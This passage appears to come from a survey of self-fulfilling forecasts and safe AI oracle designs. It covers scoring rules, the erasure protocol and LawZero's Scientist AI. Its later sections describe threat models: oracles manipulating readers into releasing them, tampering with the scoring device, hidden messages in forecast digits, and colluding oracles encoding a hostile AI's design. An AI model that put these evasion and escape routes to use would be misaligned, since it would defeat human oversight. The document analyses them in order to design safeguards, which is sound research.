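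Weak influence does not protect the principal either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every probability p* between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function f with a slope below 1 whose only fixed point is p*, but under which another report is more profitable. The proof starts with f(p) = p, where every forecast fulfils itself. The expert can then bring about any probability by reporting it, and because G is strictly convex, some other probability pays more than p*. The proof then changes f so that the event's probability is always pulled slightly towards p*. This leaves p* as the only fixed point, but if the change is small enough, the scores barely move and she still prefers the other report.

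The direction of the lie depends on how the forecast influences the outcome. If backers thought a campaign with a high forecast didn't need their help, the reaction function might be 0.9 − 0.5p, which also has its fixed point at 0.6. The analyst would then announce 0.575, which raises the true probability to about 0.61. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post behind the 2023 paper, suggested that the self-fulfilling case might explain overconfidence. If confidence helps a person succeed, the most rewarding belief is more extreme than the truth.

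### How large the errors are

For a yes-or-no event, setting the slope to zero gives the size of the error at any optimal report between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

If the optimal report is 0 or 1, the right-hand side gives the largest possible error. For the Brier score, G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the error is at most half the slope of f. For the logarithmic score, it is at most about 0.22 times the slope. Under the logarithmic score, the analyst would announce 0.824, and the true probability would be 0.712. This error of 0.112 is the largest possible under that score when the slope is 0.5. It is smaller than the error of 0.2 under the Brier score because the loss for a false claim of certainty is infinite under the logarithmic score.

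Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar upper limit for any number of outcomes. If the slope is always below some L less than 1, dividing that limit by 1 − L gives an upper limit on the distance between the report and the fixed point.

They then calculated the best-paid forecasts under the Brier score in simple worlds where f is a straight line. With two outcomes and slopes up to 0.5, the errors reach the theoretical limit. For example, if the fixed point is 0.83 and the slope is 0.25, the expert forecasts a probability of 1 and the true probability becomes 0.875. With steeper slopes the errors shrink, because the true probability moves more closely with the forecast. If the crowdfunding example had a slope of 0.9 and kept its fixed point of 0.6, the analyst would again forecast certain success, and she would be right 96% of the time. Her forecast would look very accurate, although she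 had raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.96 to improve her score.

For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reaction functions and dropped 52 because their calculations took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the announced and true lists of probabilities, so an error of 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The average distance from the fixed point was larger, 0.152.

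The error correlated more strongly with the location of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). An expert gains most from exaggerating when one outcome is already fairly likely, because G is steeper there. These numbers aren't estimates for real forecasts, since the random worlds reacted strongly to what the expert announced. The fitted line implies that the slope in its steepest direction averaged about 0.56, and few published forecasts move the odds by even half a point for every point announced.

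### A near-cure for two outcomes

The error depends on G′/G″, which the principal controls. She can make it as small as she likes by choosing

G(p) = eᴷᵖ,

for which G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. The error is then at most the slope of f divided by K, so the principal needs only an upper limit on the expert's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in this way that a scoring rule for two outcomes can bring the optimal report as close to the truth as she wants.

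The drawback is that the stakes vary hugely. For the crowdfunding campaign, the last column of the table compares how much the expert loses from a small error when the true probability is 0.75 with how much she loses when it is 0.25.

| Scoring rule | Forecast announced | True probability | Cost of an error at 0.75 relative to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.824 | 0.712 | 1 |
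| Exponential, K = 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Exponential, K = 10 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 148 |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 72 billion |

To get the error down to one percentage point, a principal who fines the expert one cent for a mistake at 0.25 would have to fine the expert $720 million for the same mistake at 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI model trained with such a rule could be much worse at forecasting in the range where the stakes are low. They also prove that under every proper rule with a similar guarantee, the stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even if the principal looks only at probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75.

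### Why three outcomes are harder

With three or more outcomes, the principal cannot ensure accurate reports through the choice of proper scoring rule. For any such rule, some reaction function with a given slope makes every optimal report wrong by more than a fixed amount.

Forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Points at the same height form a contour line, and honest experts anywhere along it have the same expected score. As with two outcomes, each report corresponds to the plane that touches the surface at that report, and the expert's expected score is the height of this plane at the true probabilities. The plane is level in the direction of the contour line, so an expert who shifts her report slightly along the line loses almost nothing through inaccuracy. She gains if the shift moves the true probabilities to where the plane is higher.

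A forecaster can gain by misreporting in an election with one favourite and two trailing candidates if any misstatement of the balance between the trailing candidates brings out more of the favourite's supporters. A small misstatement loses her little score for inaccuracy, and she gains more than that because the result becomes more predictable. She can't do this with only two outcomes, because any misstatement would also change the probability she reports for the favourite.

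Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the slope of f is small, the unavoidable error is at least about 1.3% of the slope. Their upper limit on the error for the Brier score with three outcomes is about 82% of the slope, so a better rule might still reduce the error a great deal.

### Choosing among correct forecasts

Even a rule that produced only correct forecasts would let the expert choose among them when there are several. The newspaper forecast of a bank run had fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expert expects a Brier score of −0.09 from reporting 0.1 or 0.9, and −0.24 from reporting 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point lying between others, as 0.6 does here, never has the highest expected score.

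An expert who may announce anything gets her highest expected score, −0.054, by forecasting that a run is certain, which makes the run 94.6% likely. The exponential rule would bring her forecast close to the correct one near 0.9, because her score rises with the probability of a run. The principal could use the mirror-image rule, G(p) = e⁻ᴷᵖ, to favour the correct forecast near 0.1, but only if she already knew which outcome she wanted and that the expert could bring it about.

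Heitzig thinks the main danger of asking an AI system for self-consistent answers is this freedom to choose among them, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to pick one. He would have the system report a set of probabilities, determined by a fixed rule, instead of a single probability.

### Why a correct conditional forecast may still not pay

Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of several correct answers, but the expert still has reason to lie. The adviser who understated one campaign's chances gave a true forecast for the campaign that ran. Boeken and colleagues show that if the principal doesn't know how people will respond to the forecasts, the forecast for the chosen action can be false too.

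Suppose a manager must choose between two contractors. The first finishes late 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The manager doesn't believe any forecast of lateness below 20% and passes over a contractor who has one. If the expert honestly reports 0.1 and 0.5, he hires the second contractor and she expects a Brier score of −0.25. If she reports 0.2 for the first contractor, he hires that one and she expects −0.09 − 0.01 = −0.10. Her false forecast is for the contractor he hires, and it happens to get him the better one. Paying her extra for success, as Othman and Sandholm's rule does, doesn't remove her incentive to lie, because she would expect 0.25 for honesty and 0.80 for the lie.

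The general theorem applies to any scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of some predictable outcome distribution has a higher expected score than a correct forecast of some less predictable one. All strictly proper rules in common use meet this condition. For any such rule, there is some way of responding to the forecasts that makes a false report about the chosen action the best one, even if every action always has some chance of being chosen. The earlier remedies avoid this problem because the principal knows how the forecasts will lead to an action and can design the payment around that.

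### Fines for misreporting

A principal might try to check the forecast itself. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies experts who may be audited, as a financial institution might be if a court demanded its documents. The expert receives a proper score minus an expected fine, which grows with the distance between her report and the event's probability before her announcement. In one of Chan's models, the true probability then moves part of the way towards the announced one. The crowdfunding example is the case where the probability starts at 0.6 and moves halfway.

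Let the expected fine be (c/2)(p − 0.6)². The analyst's best report under the Brier score is then

0.6 + 0.1/c,

as long as this is at most 1. With c = 1 she announces 0.7, and with c = 10 she announces 0.61. No fine, however large, makes 0.6 her best report. Close to the truth the fine is almost zero, while the gain from influencing backers is still a tenth of a point for each point of exaggeration. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper rule and for all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 except one half.

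A fixed salary with the same audits does work. Since the analyst's score no longer depends on the outcome, she has nothing to gain from influencing it, and she avoids the fine by reporting 0.6. But an auditor has to find out how far a forecast was from the truth, and Chan admits that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. He also doesn't know how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

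The honest forecast by Chan's standard differs from the fixed point when publishing a forecast would affect the event. In his second model, confident forecasts make a contest closer, for instance because supporters of the likely winner stay at home. If a candidate had a 0.8 chance before the announcement, publishing 0.8 would lower that chance to about 0.69. A forecast of about 0.73 would be correct after publication, but an auditor using Chan's standard would fine the forecaster for it.

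### Estimating the error from repeated outcomes

Boeken and colleagues found a way to use only the outcomes to get the same effect as a salary with audits. The expert has a reason to manipulate events because her expected Brier score includes the term −q(1 − q), where q is the true probability. If the principal could remove that term and penalize only the error in her forecast p, (p − q)², which they call the *divergence*, every correct forecast would earn zero and every incorrect one would earn less.

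One outcome isn't enough to tell the two parts apart, but two are. Suppose two similar campaigns run after the same announcement p, and each succeeds or fails independently with probability f(p). Writing y₁ and y₂ for the results, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the principal charges the expert

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

The two errors are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, (p − f(p))². If the analyst announces certain success, she pays a fine of 1 if both campaigns fail and nothing otherwise. Both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she pays 0.04 on average. If she announces 0.6, she sometimes pays and sometimes receives money, and the average is zero. Exaggerating therefore costs her 0.04 on average, whereas it earned her an extra 0.04 under the Brier score.

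This is the smallest case of the formula that Boeken and colleagues give. For n outcomes with an observed success rate r, the charge is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

With conditional forecasts, the principal calculates this for each action and averages the results, weighted by how often people took each action. Nobody needs to know the probability of each action in advance, as she would if she divided the scores by it. The forecast can also affect the outcome in ways other than through the action, as long as some correct forecast exists. If nobody takes an action, its forecast still goes unchecked, so the expert has no incentive to get it right but no longer gains by steering people away from that action.

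The method doesn't work for one-time events, like an election or the collapse of a particular bank, because the formula needs at least two outcomes for each action that people take. The outcomes must also be independent. If the same news made both campaigns succeed or both fail, the product would be an ordinary Brier score again, and the analyst would go back to announcing certain success.

### Correct forecasts that do harm

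All these remedies are meant to make forecasts accurate, but a forecast can be accurate because it caused something bad. Van Amsterdam and co-authors made this point about prediction models in 2025, and Boeken and colleagues take it up. Suppose surgeons operate only on patients whose forecast chance of survival is at least 0.5, and a certain kind of patient survives with probability 0.6 after the operation and 0.2 without it. If an expert forecasts 0.2 for such a patient, the forecast is correct because the surgeons don't operate, but a forecast of 0.6 would also have been correct because they would have operated.

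Under the Brier score she expects −0.16 for the first forecast and −0.24 for the second, so she chooses the first, under which more patients die. Scoring her only on the divergence removes this preference but gives her no reason to favour the one that leads to more survivors. A conditional forecast, 0.6 with the operation and 0.2 without it, would let the surgeons compare their options. To make sure she gives it, the hospital has to pay her partly for survival, as in the rule that adds a small forecast score to the principal's utility when the options are known to differ.

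## Counterfactual oracles and erasure events

The hospital could get honest conditional forecasts by paying its expert partly for patient survival, but only because it can specify and measure the result it wants. An *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, is appealing partly because its developers can reward it for accuracy alone, without having to write down what people value. But people act on an oracle's answers, so a capable enough oracle could get more reward by choosing answers for their effect on readers.

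### The reward for manipulating readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic model. They assume that the developers have sealed the oracle off perfectly, so it can affect the world only through its answers. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, perhaps through a trick, a bribe or a threat, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward would therefore give such an answer to any question.

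They cite only weak evidence that people would fall for this, from informal games in which one player, acting as the oracle, often talked another into letting the oracle out. They make the assumption anyway because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily capable oracle should also be safe with a weaker one.

An oracle can have a reason to manipulate people even if it has no chance of escape. The analyst who announced that a crowdfunding campaign was certain to succeed gained 0.04 because her forecast made the result more predictable. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones where humans are dead or a hostile AI is in control.

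### The erasure protocol

The simplest precaution is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer and give it no reward. It then has no reason to manipulate its readers, but no reason to answer well either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only in rare cases where nobody will ever read the answer. The protocol works like this:

1. The principal asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and names the source from which an automatic system will later take the true value.
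2. The oracle gives an answer o, which goes into a sealed store.
3. A random draw that the oracle can neither predict nor affect decides whether an *erasure event* E happens. Its probability, ε, is small.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody reads o. The automatic system waits for the true value of F, rewards the oracle with a proper score S(F, o), and ends the episode.

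The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. On average the oracle expects ε times its expected score after an erasure. It cannot change ε, and an answer that nobody reads cannot change F, so its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing, because they read it only after the reward is fixed at zero.

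Giving the oracle zero reward when no erasure occurs is harmless only because the oracle cannot affect the draw that determines whether one occurs. If it could, it would do best to avoid erasures under Brier scores, which are never positive, and to cause them under a rule with positive scores.

The principal can ask several questions at once and add up the scores. She can also ask which of several events is most likely and how likely it is, but then the oracle chooses which event it is scored on, as the expert with two advertising campaigns did. Suppose three companies have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of making the largest profit. Under the Brier score, if the oracle names a company and gives its correct probability, its expected score is −0.25, −0.21 or −0.16 respectively, so it names the least likely company. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require G to increase with the probability, as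 Othman and Sandholm did under the max rule. With a bonus of 1 for naming the right company, the expected scores become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small simulation in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody read its forecast. If the forecast was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased, and its error in those episodes fell to zero.

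Its error on published forecasts did not. If a company would earn 6 when its forecast goes unread, a network that has learned to predict unread profits forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once that forecast is published. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. Across all 26 companies, the formula implies a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts, even for a network that predicts every unread profit perfectly. The simulation confirms that the network learns to forecast what would happen if no one read its forecasts. It doesn't test whether the design is safe, because such a simple network couldn't have manipulated anyone.

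### Compared with a randomised decision

The erasure protocol and a randomised decision rule both score the forecaster on a branch selected by chance. Under a randomised decision rule, the expert's report sets the probability of each action, so the principal has to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Under the erasure protocol, the principal scores the oracle only if an erasure occurs, which has probability ε whatever the oracle answers. This multiplies every expected score by the same ε and doesn't change which answer is best, so the principal doesn't need to weight the scores.

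She could also score the published answers and divide those scores by 1 − ε, but a published forecast affects the event, so the analyst would again have a reason to announce certain success. The erasure protocol therefore elicits a forecast only for the case where nobody reads it, while a randomised decision rule elicits a forecast for every action.

A principal who wants forecasts for several actions can combine erasure with randomization. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors actually test the treatment after an erasure. A firm could ask for forecasts of campaigns A and B, and run the one with the better forecast whenever it reads the answer. After an erasure, it would toss a coin to choose a campaign, run it and score its forecast. The forecasts don't affect the coin toss, so the oracle does best by reporting truthfully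 on both campaigns.

If the firm erases one answer in fifty, it runs B by chance one time in a hundred. This lowers its average chance of success by 0.0025, the same as a randomised rule that draws B one time in a hundred. But the promise is easier to keep, because a firm that tosses a coin after an erasure hasn't seen the forecasts. The manager who had to hire the slower developer already knew from the market which one was slower. The firm may still be tempted to open the sealed store or ask again. It also learns less, because it has to ignore the results of every campaign it ran after reading a forecast.

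### A forecast of the unread world

Suppose the crowdfunding campaign has a 0.5 chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast. The reaction function f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p doesn't determine this number, because it covers only what happens after an announcement. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.5. Once backers have read this, the true probability is

f(0.5) = 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55,

so the published forecast is wrong by 0.05. A forecast of 0.6 would have been correct. Still, the error is much smaller than that of the analyst who announced certain success, which was 0.2, and the oracle had nothing to gain by moving the backers. Chan's auditors counted a forecast as honest if it matched the event's probability before the announcement. The erasure protocol rewards exactly that forecast without an audit.

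The error can be much larger. In the epidemic where the government imposes distancing after any alarming forecast, many people fall ill if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle therefore forecasts many cases, the government reads the forecast and imposes distancing, and few people fall ill. The forecast is badly wrong, but it showed the government what would happen without distancing.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that the design doesn't need a reward function. A system that predicts the next item in a series of observations can treat an erasure as one more observation and predict what would follow it. He also suggested measuring how manipulative a prediction might be by comparing the system's predictions with and without assuming an erasure. For the crowdfunding campaign, these would be 0.5 and 0.6. The comparison relies on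 the system predicting honestly in both cases. A system maximising its Brier score on published forecasts would predict 1 instead of 0.6.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. The principal lists answers she is confident are harmless, in the simplest case "yes" and "no". She could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and accept only shorter ones. The oracle would still get the highest reward by escaping, but no answer on the list would let it escape.

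The principal could ask which of five companies' shares will do best next week and give the oracle a reward of 1 if it names the best performer, 0.75 if it names the runner-up, and so on down to 0 for the worst. She could also base the reward on her own judgement. For example, she could ask which research project to fund, fund both the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better she thinks its choice turned out.

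This design doesn't stop an answer from bringing about the event it predicts. Suppose a crowdfunding campaign would have a 0.45 chance of success if the oracle stayed silent, and backers treat "yes" as a forecast of 1 and "no" as a forecast of 0. With the same reaction function as before, "yes" would be right with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.7. The oracle therefore says "yes", although "no" would be more likely to be right if nobody heard the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it, but the principal may not know which questions those are.

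Several short answers can also carry as much information as one long answer. If five bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers (ten bits), the principal might ask two oracles for five bits each. If she cannot check the first half before she receives the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. She can avoid this by splitting the question into parts that she can check one at a time.

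### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Wei Dai (2019) argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the erasure protocol is a familiar kind of machine learning. In supervised learning, a system is trained to reduce the difference between its answers and the correct labels. An erasure event means that the developers have picked the current question as a training example. They produce the label without letting the system's answer influence it, and they keep training the system for as long as it is in use.

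Paul Christiano had already proposed random selection of this kind in the Arbital post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally train a system on old data and then use it on new questions, which may differ from the old ones. If they instead choose the training questions at random after the system has answered, nothing in a question shows whether it will be used for training. The system's average performance on the training questions is then a fair guide to its performance on the rest.

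A developer who trains on labels that the system's answers cannot influence already has the most important part of the design. Erasures add protection against changes in the questions, but they protect much less well against rare disasters. If a system answers a million questions, a hundred of them disastrously, and the developers check one in a thousand at random, they have about a 90% chance of missing all hundred.

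Dai objected to Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful", since the protocol leaves several dangers in place. For example, an oracle that predicts human behaviour only approximately might imitate something human-like with values that no human has. In the comments, Alex Turner pointed out that the grading system is a physical device, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Dai at first thought that a simple comparison with an independent label would be hard to hack, then changed his mind. Until tampering becomes possible, a system that reduces its true error behaves the same as one that reduces the error the device records, so training cannot separate them. Even a system that reduces its true error might try to change the label. Dai concluded that developers would need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", which acts as though it cannot influence the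 label even when it can.

### Too few erasures to learn from

With an erasure rate of 1%, a system that needs 2,000 scored answers has to answer about 200,000 questions. A higher rate speeds up learning, but the principal loses more answers. Learning is also slower for questions about the distant future, because a ten-year forecast can't be scored for ten years.

The zero reward for published answers can also mislead a system that learns from it, because zero is the best possible Brier score and a published answer would get a perfect score however bad it was. The developers can avoid this by not training on published answers. They can also train the system on historical data first and use erasures to correct it as the world changes, which requires far fewer erasures. The system may still perform badly while it adjusts, and Dai warns that it might do so in a harmful way.

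### Asking again, and oracles that read one another

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the principal from asking again after an erasure, because the oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second answer. Suppose a crowdfunding site always asks a fresh copy of the oracle after an erasure, until it has a forecast to publish. The first oracle is then scored in a world where backers have read a copy's forecast. If all the copies report p, the campaign succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, and p is accurate only if it is 0.6. The accurate forecast is again a fixed point, and in the bank run example, which had three fixed points, any of them could result.

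Hudson and Treutlein doubt that users would obey the ban, since they could reword the question or ask a related one whose answer reveals the answer to the first. One remedy would be for the oracle to assume that every later answer will be erased too. But at an erasure rate of 1%, the probability of five erasures in a row is one in ten billion, and the oracle would be forecasting how a principal behaves after asking five times and getting no answer.

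The same thing can happen with two oracles and no repeated questions. In an example from Hudson and Treutlein, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When an erasure hides one oracle's answer, people still read the other's. Each oracle therefore forecasts prices after people have reacted to the other's answer, and the two answers can agree only at a fixed point.

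If both companies used the same random draw, both answers would disappear together and each oracle would forecast a world without either answer. This would require every developer of an influential oracle to cooperate. Hudson and Treutlein also consider an oracle that forecasts a world in which no oracle can exist. This would avoid the problem, but such a world might be very unlike ours, and nobody knows how to train a system to predict it.

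They suggest a compromise in which the oracle forecasts what would happen if a much simpler forecaster with fixed answers replaced it. If the simple forecaster always announced 0.5 for the crowdfunding campaign, the oracle would report f(0.5) = 0.55. Publishing this report would raise the true probability to 0.575, so the error would be half that of the ordinary erasure design.

### Messages planted in the erased world

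The protocol assumes that nobody reads an erased answer, but the answer has to stay in storage until the automatic system scores it. Dai's list of remaining dangers includes a hostile agent that gains control of the reward. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price two days ahead, an erasure hides the forecast, and a hostile AI takes power the next day. That AI could read the stored forecast and move the share price to match it.

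It would have a reason to do this only for forecasts that help it in the other branch, where people read the answer. For example, the last decimal places of the forecast might contain instructions that lead people to build the hostile AI sooner. An oracle that foresaw this would earn a perfect score by including the instructions. If several oracles' forecasts overlap in time, such a message could pass from later oracles to earlier ones, so even a distant takeover could influence today's answers.

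The scheme relies on an unusual motive, because the hostile AI must do a favour in one branch for a benefit in a branch that, from its point of view, never happened. Somebody must also be going to build the AI anyway, or the erased world will contain nobody to keep the bargain. The principal can make the scheme harder by asking only about the near future, which leaves little time for a takeover. She can also break the chain by leaving gaps between forecasts, or by consulting no oracles after an erasure until the result is known.

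### Oracles that choose alike

Two counterfactual oracles might strike this bargain without a hostile AI to start it. Armstrong's *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes two oracles that each hide in their answers the design of an AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. When an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people will usually still read the second's. If they build the AI, it makes the first oracle's forecast come true. With an erasure rate of 1%, the second oracle's answer is public in 99% of the cases where the first can earn a reward.

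Neither oracle can make the other cooperate, and hiding the message doesn't increase an oracle's own reward, so an oracle that treats the other's answer as fixed has no reason to take part. The scheme works only if each oracle reasons that a similar oracle facing a similar choice will decide as it does, which philosophers call *superrationality*. Armstrong doesn't claim that superrational oracles would automatically cooperate, since that depends on their incentives and on the precautions people take. He thinks low-bandwidth oracles could also cooperate this way, though it would take many of them to spell out a design.

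Training an oracle to treat other answers as fixed may not be enough if other oracles in the world reason differently. One of them could commit in advance to sending a message that brings about an AI that rewards only oracles that also sent such a message. The first oracle would then gain by sending one too, even while treating the other's answer as fixed. A shared random draw would also remove this incentive, because neither oracle would earn anything when people could read the other's message. However, it protects only against oracles that use the same draw.

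A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that the problem could arise without any bargaining. Suppose one oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. If both forecasts happen to encode the same hostile AI, that AI could arrange the markets and the harvests to match. Each forecast would then correctly describe the world without the oracle that made it. The commenter proposed that each oracle should assume that every computation equivalent to its own produces a blank, which would silence its copies as well. The proposal depends on a formal specification of what counts as a computation, which he admitted might be hard to give.

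### What training leaves open

These objections matter only if the oracle reasons in particular ways, and its training may not determine how it reasons. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which no forecast ever affected its own outcome. An oracle that predicts the real world and one that predicts a world without its forecasts would make the same predictions on that data. Their predictions would differ only once people started acting on the answers.

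Several other differences are invisible in the same way. An oracle might treat each question separately, or it might choose its answers to influence what people ask next. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy over time would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would gain from being asked no more questions. Erasures don't remove these incentives, because a published answer earns no reward itself but can still affect later questions. An oracle might also take into account what similar systems would do, and this would not lower its score on the historical data.

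Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that training produces an oracle that treats each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it. They are more specifically hopeful about fixed points, because training may favour an oracle that simply reports its estimate over one that maximises its score. When several forecasts would each come true if made, the score-maximising oracle picks the highest-scoring one, while the other has no preference among them. Both must first work out the estimate, so simply reporting it takes less calculation.

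They think the safest oracle would ignore every effect of its answers, including what they reveal about how similar systems will behave, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default. An erasure protocol gives an oracle a reason to forecast what would happen if no one read its answer, but the oracle may still know that people usually read its answers. An oracle unaware of this would be safer, but developers would have to remove the knowledge from the system or keep every hint of it out of the training data, even the fact that machines can make predictions.

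### The reader is never in the unread world

Heitzig objects that even a perfect counterfactual oracle answers the wrong question. It tells someone how likely an event is if she never learns the answer, but she knows she is about to read it. If the event depends on what she then believes, the oracle has given her the probability for a situation she is not in. In the crowdfunding example, a backer reads that the campaign has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, but once the forecast has been read, the chance is 0.55.

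Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead, which can be a range that starts from the unread probability. For the crowdfunding campaign, announcing 0.5 makes the true probability 0.55, announcing 0.55 makes it 0.575, and so on towards 0.6, so the oracle reports "between 0.5 and 0.6". Whichever number in this range the backers settle on, the true probability stays within the range. Heitzig proves that this method gives the smallest self-consistent range if a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, a small change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump, and people react to a range no more strongly than to some number inside it.

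If several forecasts would come true, the range extends only to the one that these repeated corrections approach. In Heitzig's start-up example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, and the probability if nobody reads the forecast is 0.4. Under the same conditions, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.4. The oracle does not have to choose among the forecasts, but the range does not show that a higher one would also have come true.

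To work out the range, the oracle has to know how people would react to forecasts that it doesn't publish. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since each outcome shows only how people reacted to the announcement they actually read. Erased episodes don't help, because they reveal only the probability when nobody reads the forecast. The range can also be useless when people react against a forecast. In the epidemic, there will certainly be many cases if nobody hears a forecast and few if the government hears the first one, so the oracle would have to report "anywhere from 0 to 1". The counterfactual oracle would at least have told the government to expect many cases if it did nothing.

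## Predictors given no choice of answer

Payment rules and erasures are meant to make the honest report pay best, but the expert still chooses what to report. Two proposals from 2026 are designed to remove that choice.

The more ambitious of them comes from LawZero, the organisation where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio directs research. LawZero wants to avoid what it calls "implicit agency", goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. It proposes replacing today's assistants, which learn to imitate and please people, with a *Scientist AI* that only explains and predicts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as pursuing intelligence while limiting what the system can do and how far it seeks goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally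 that such a predictor would be safe.

### A target fixed by the data

The predictor Q receives a context x and a statement y, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its developers choose a prior P₀, which gives some probability to every model of the world they consider, and a dataset D of past observations, which stays fixed during training. The right answer to every question is then the *Bayesian posterior*,

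P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

which is the probability that the prior implies once the observations are known. The training objective J must be zero when Q matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise.

The Brier score rewarded the analyst who announced that a crowdfunding campaign was certain to succeed, because her announcement made the result more predictable. J compares Q with the posterior, so Q does not score better when the world is more predictable. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues call Q honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on the effects of those answers.

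Most of the data would be text, and a system that learned to imitate its writers might also pick up their goals. The developers therefore label every record. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts, while almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said. The claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards, for example, is recorded only as a statement in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ. A component called the Explainer must include "this claim is true" among the possible explanations of the record, and Q learns to give that explanation a probability.

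### Training that ignores consequences

In *consequence-invariant training*, the effects of a predictor's published answers never feed back into its updates or selection. Developers may not reward an answer for its results or choose between saved versions of the predictor by comparing how their published forecasts turned out. They may, however, train it to predict the consequences of an answer. They may also add later events to the dataset for another training run, so published forecasts can still affect the data a future predictor learns from.

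The formal requirement is about symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, and let σQ be the predictor Q after this relabelling. If ν gives the probability of each training step, then

ν(σQ₂ | σQ₁) = ν(Q₂ | Q₁)

must hold for every step from a predictor Q₁ to a predictor Q₂. In other words, training may not favour one future over another that the prior treats as its equal.

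Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. Any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the predictor publishes for a step to the right becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could steer the counter to 10 by forecasting 3/4 below 10 and 1/4 above it. Swapping left and right turns this predictor into one that steers to −10. A predictor that is unchanged by the swap cannot steer to 10 or −10, but it could still steer to zero.

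The requirement gives less protection when the possible outcomes are not symmetric. If every forecast of the crowdfunding campaign is equally likely beforehand, success has a prior probability of 0.55 and failure 0.45. No relabelling that preserves probabilities can swap the two, so symmetry alone doesn't rule out a bias towards success. Bengio and colleagues also say that the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the informal ban on feedback still needs study.

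### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training produces many imperfect predictors before it gets close to the posterior, and some of them might be dangerous. The developers define danger in terms of a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A *guardrail* uses Q to estimate how much an answer would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the developers set.

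Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with nearly the same value of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem holds because a limit on the share in every band also limits the average across bands. It is useful only if C and R are small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

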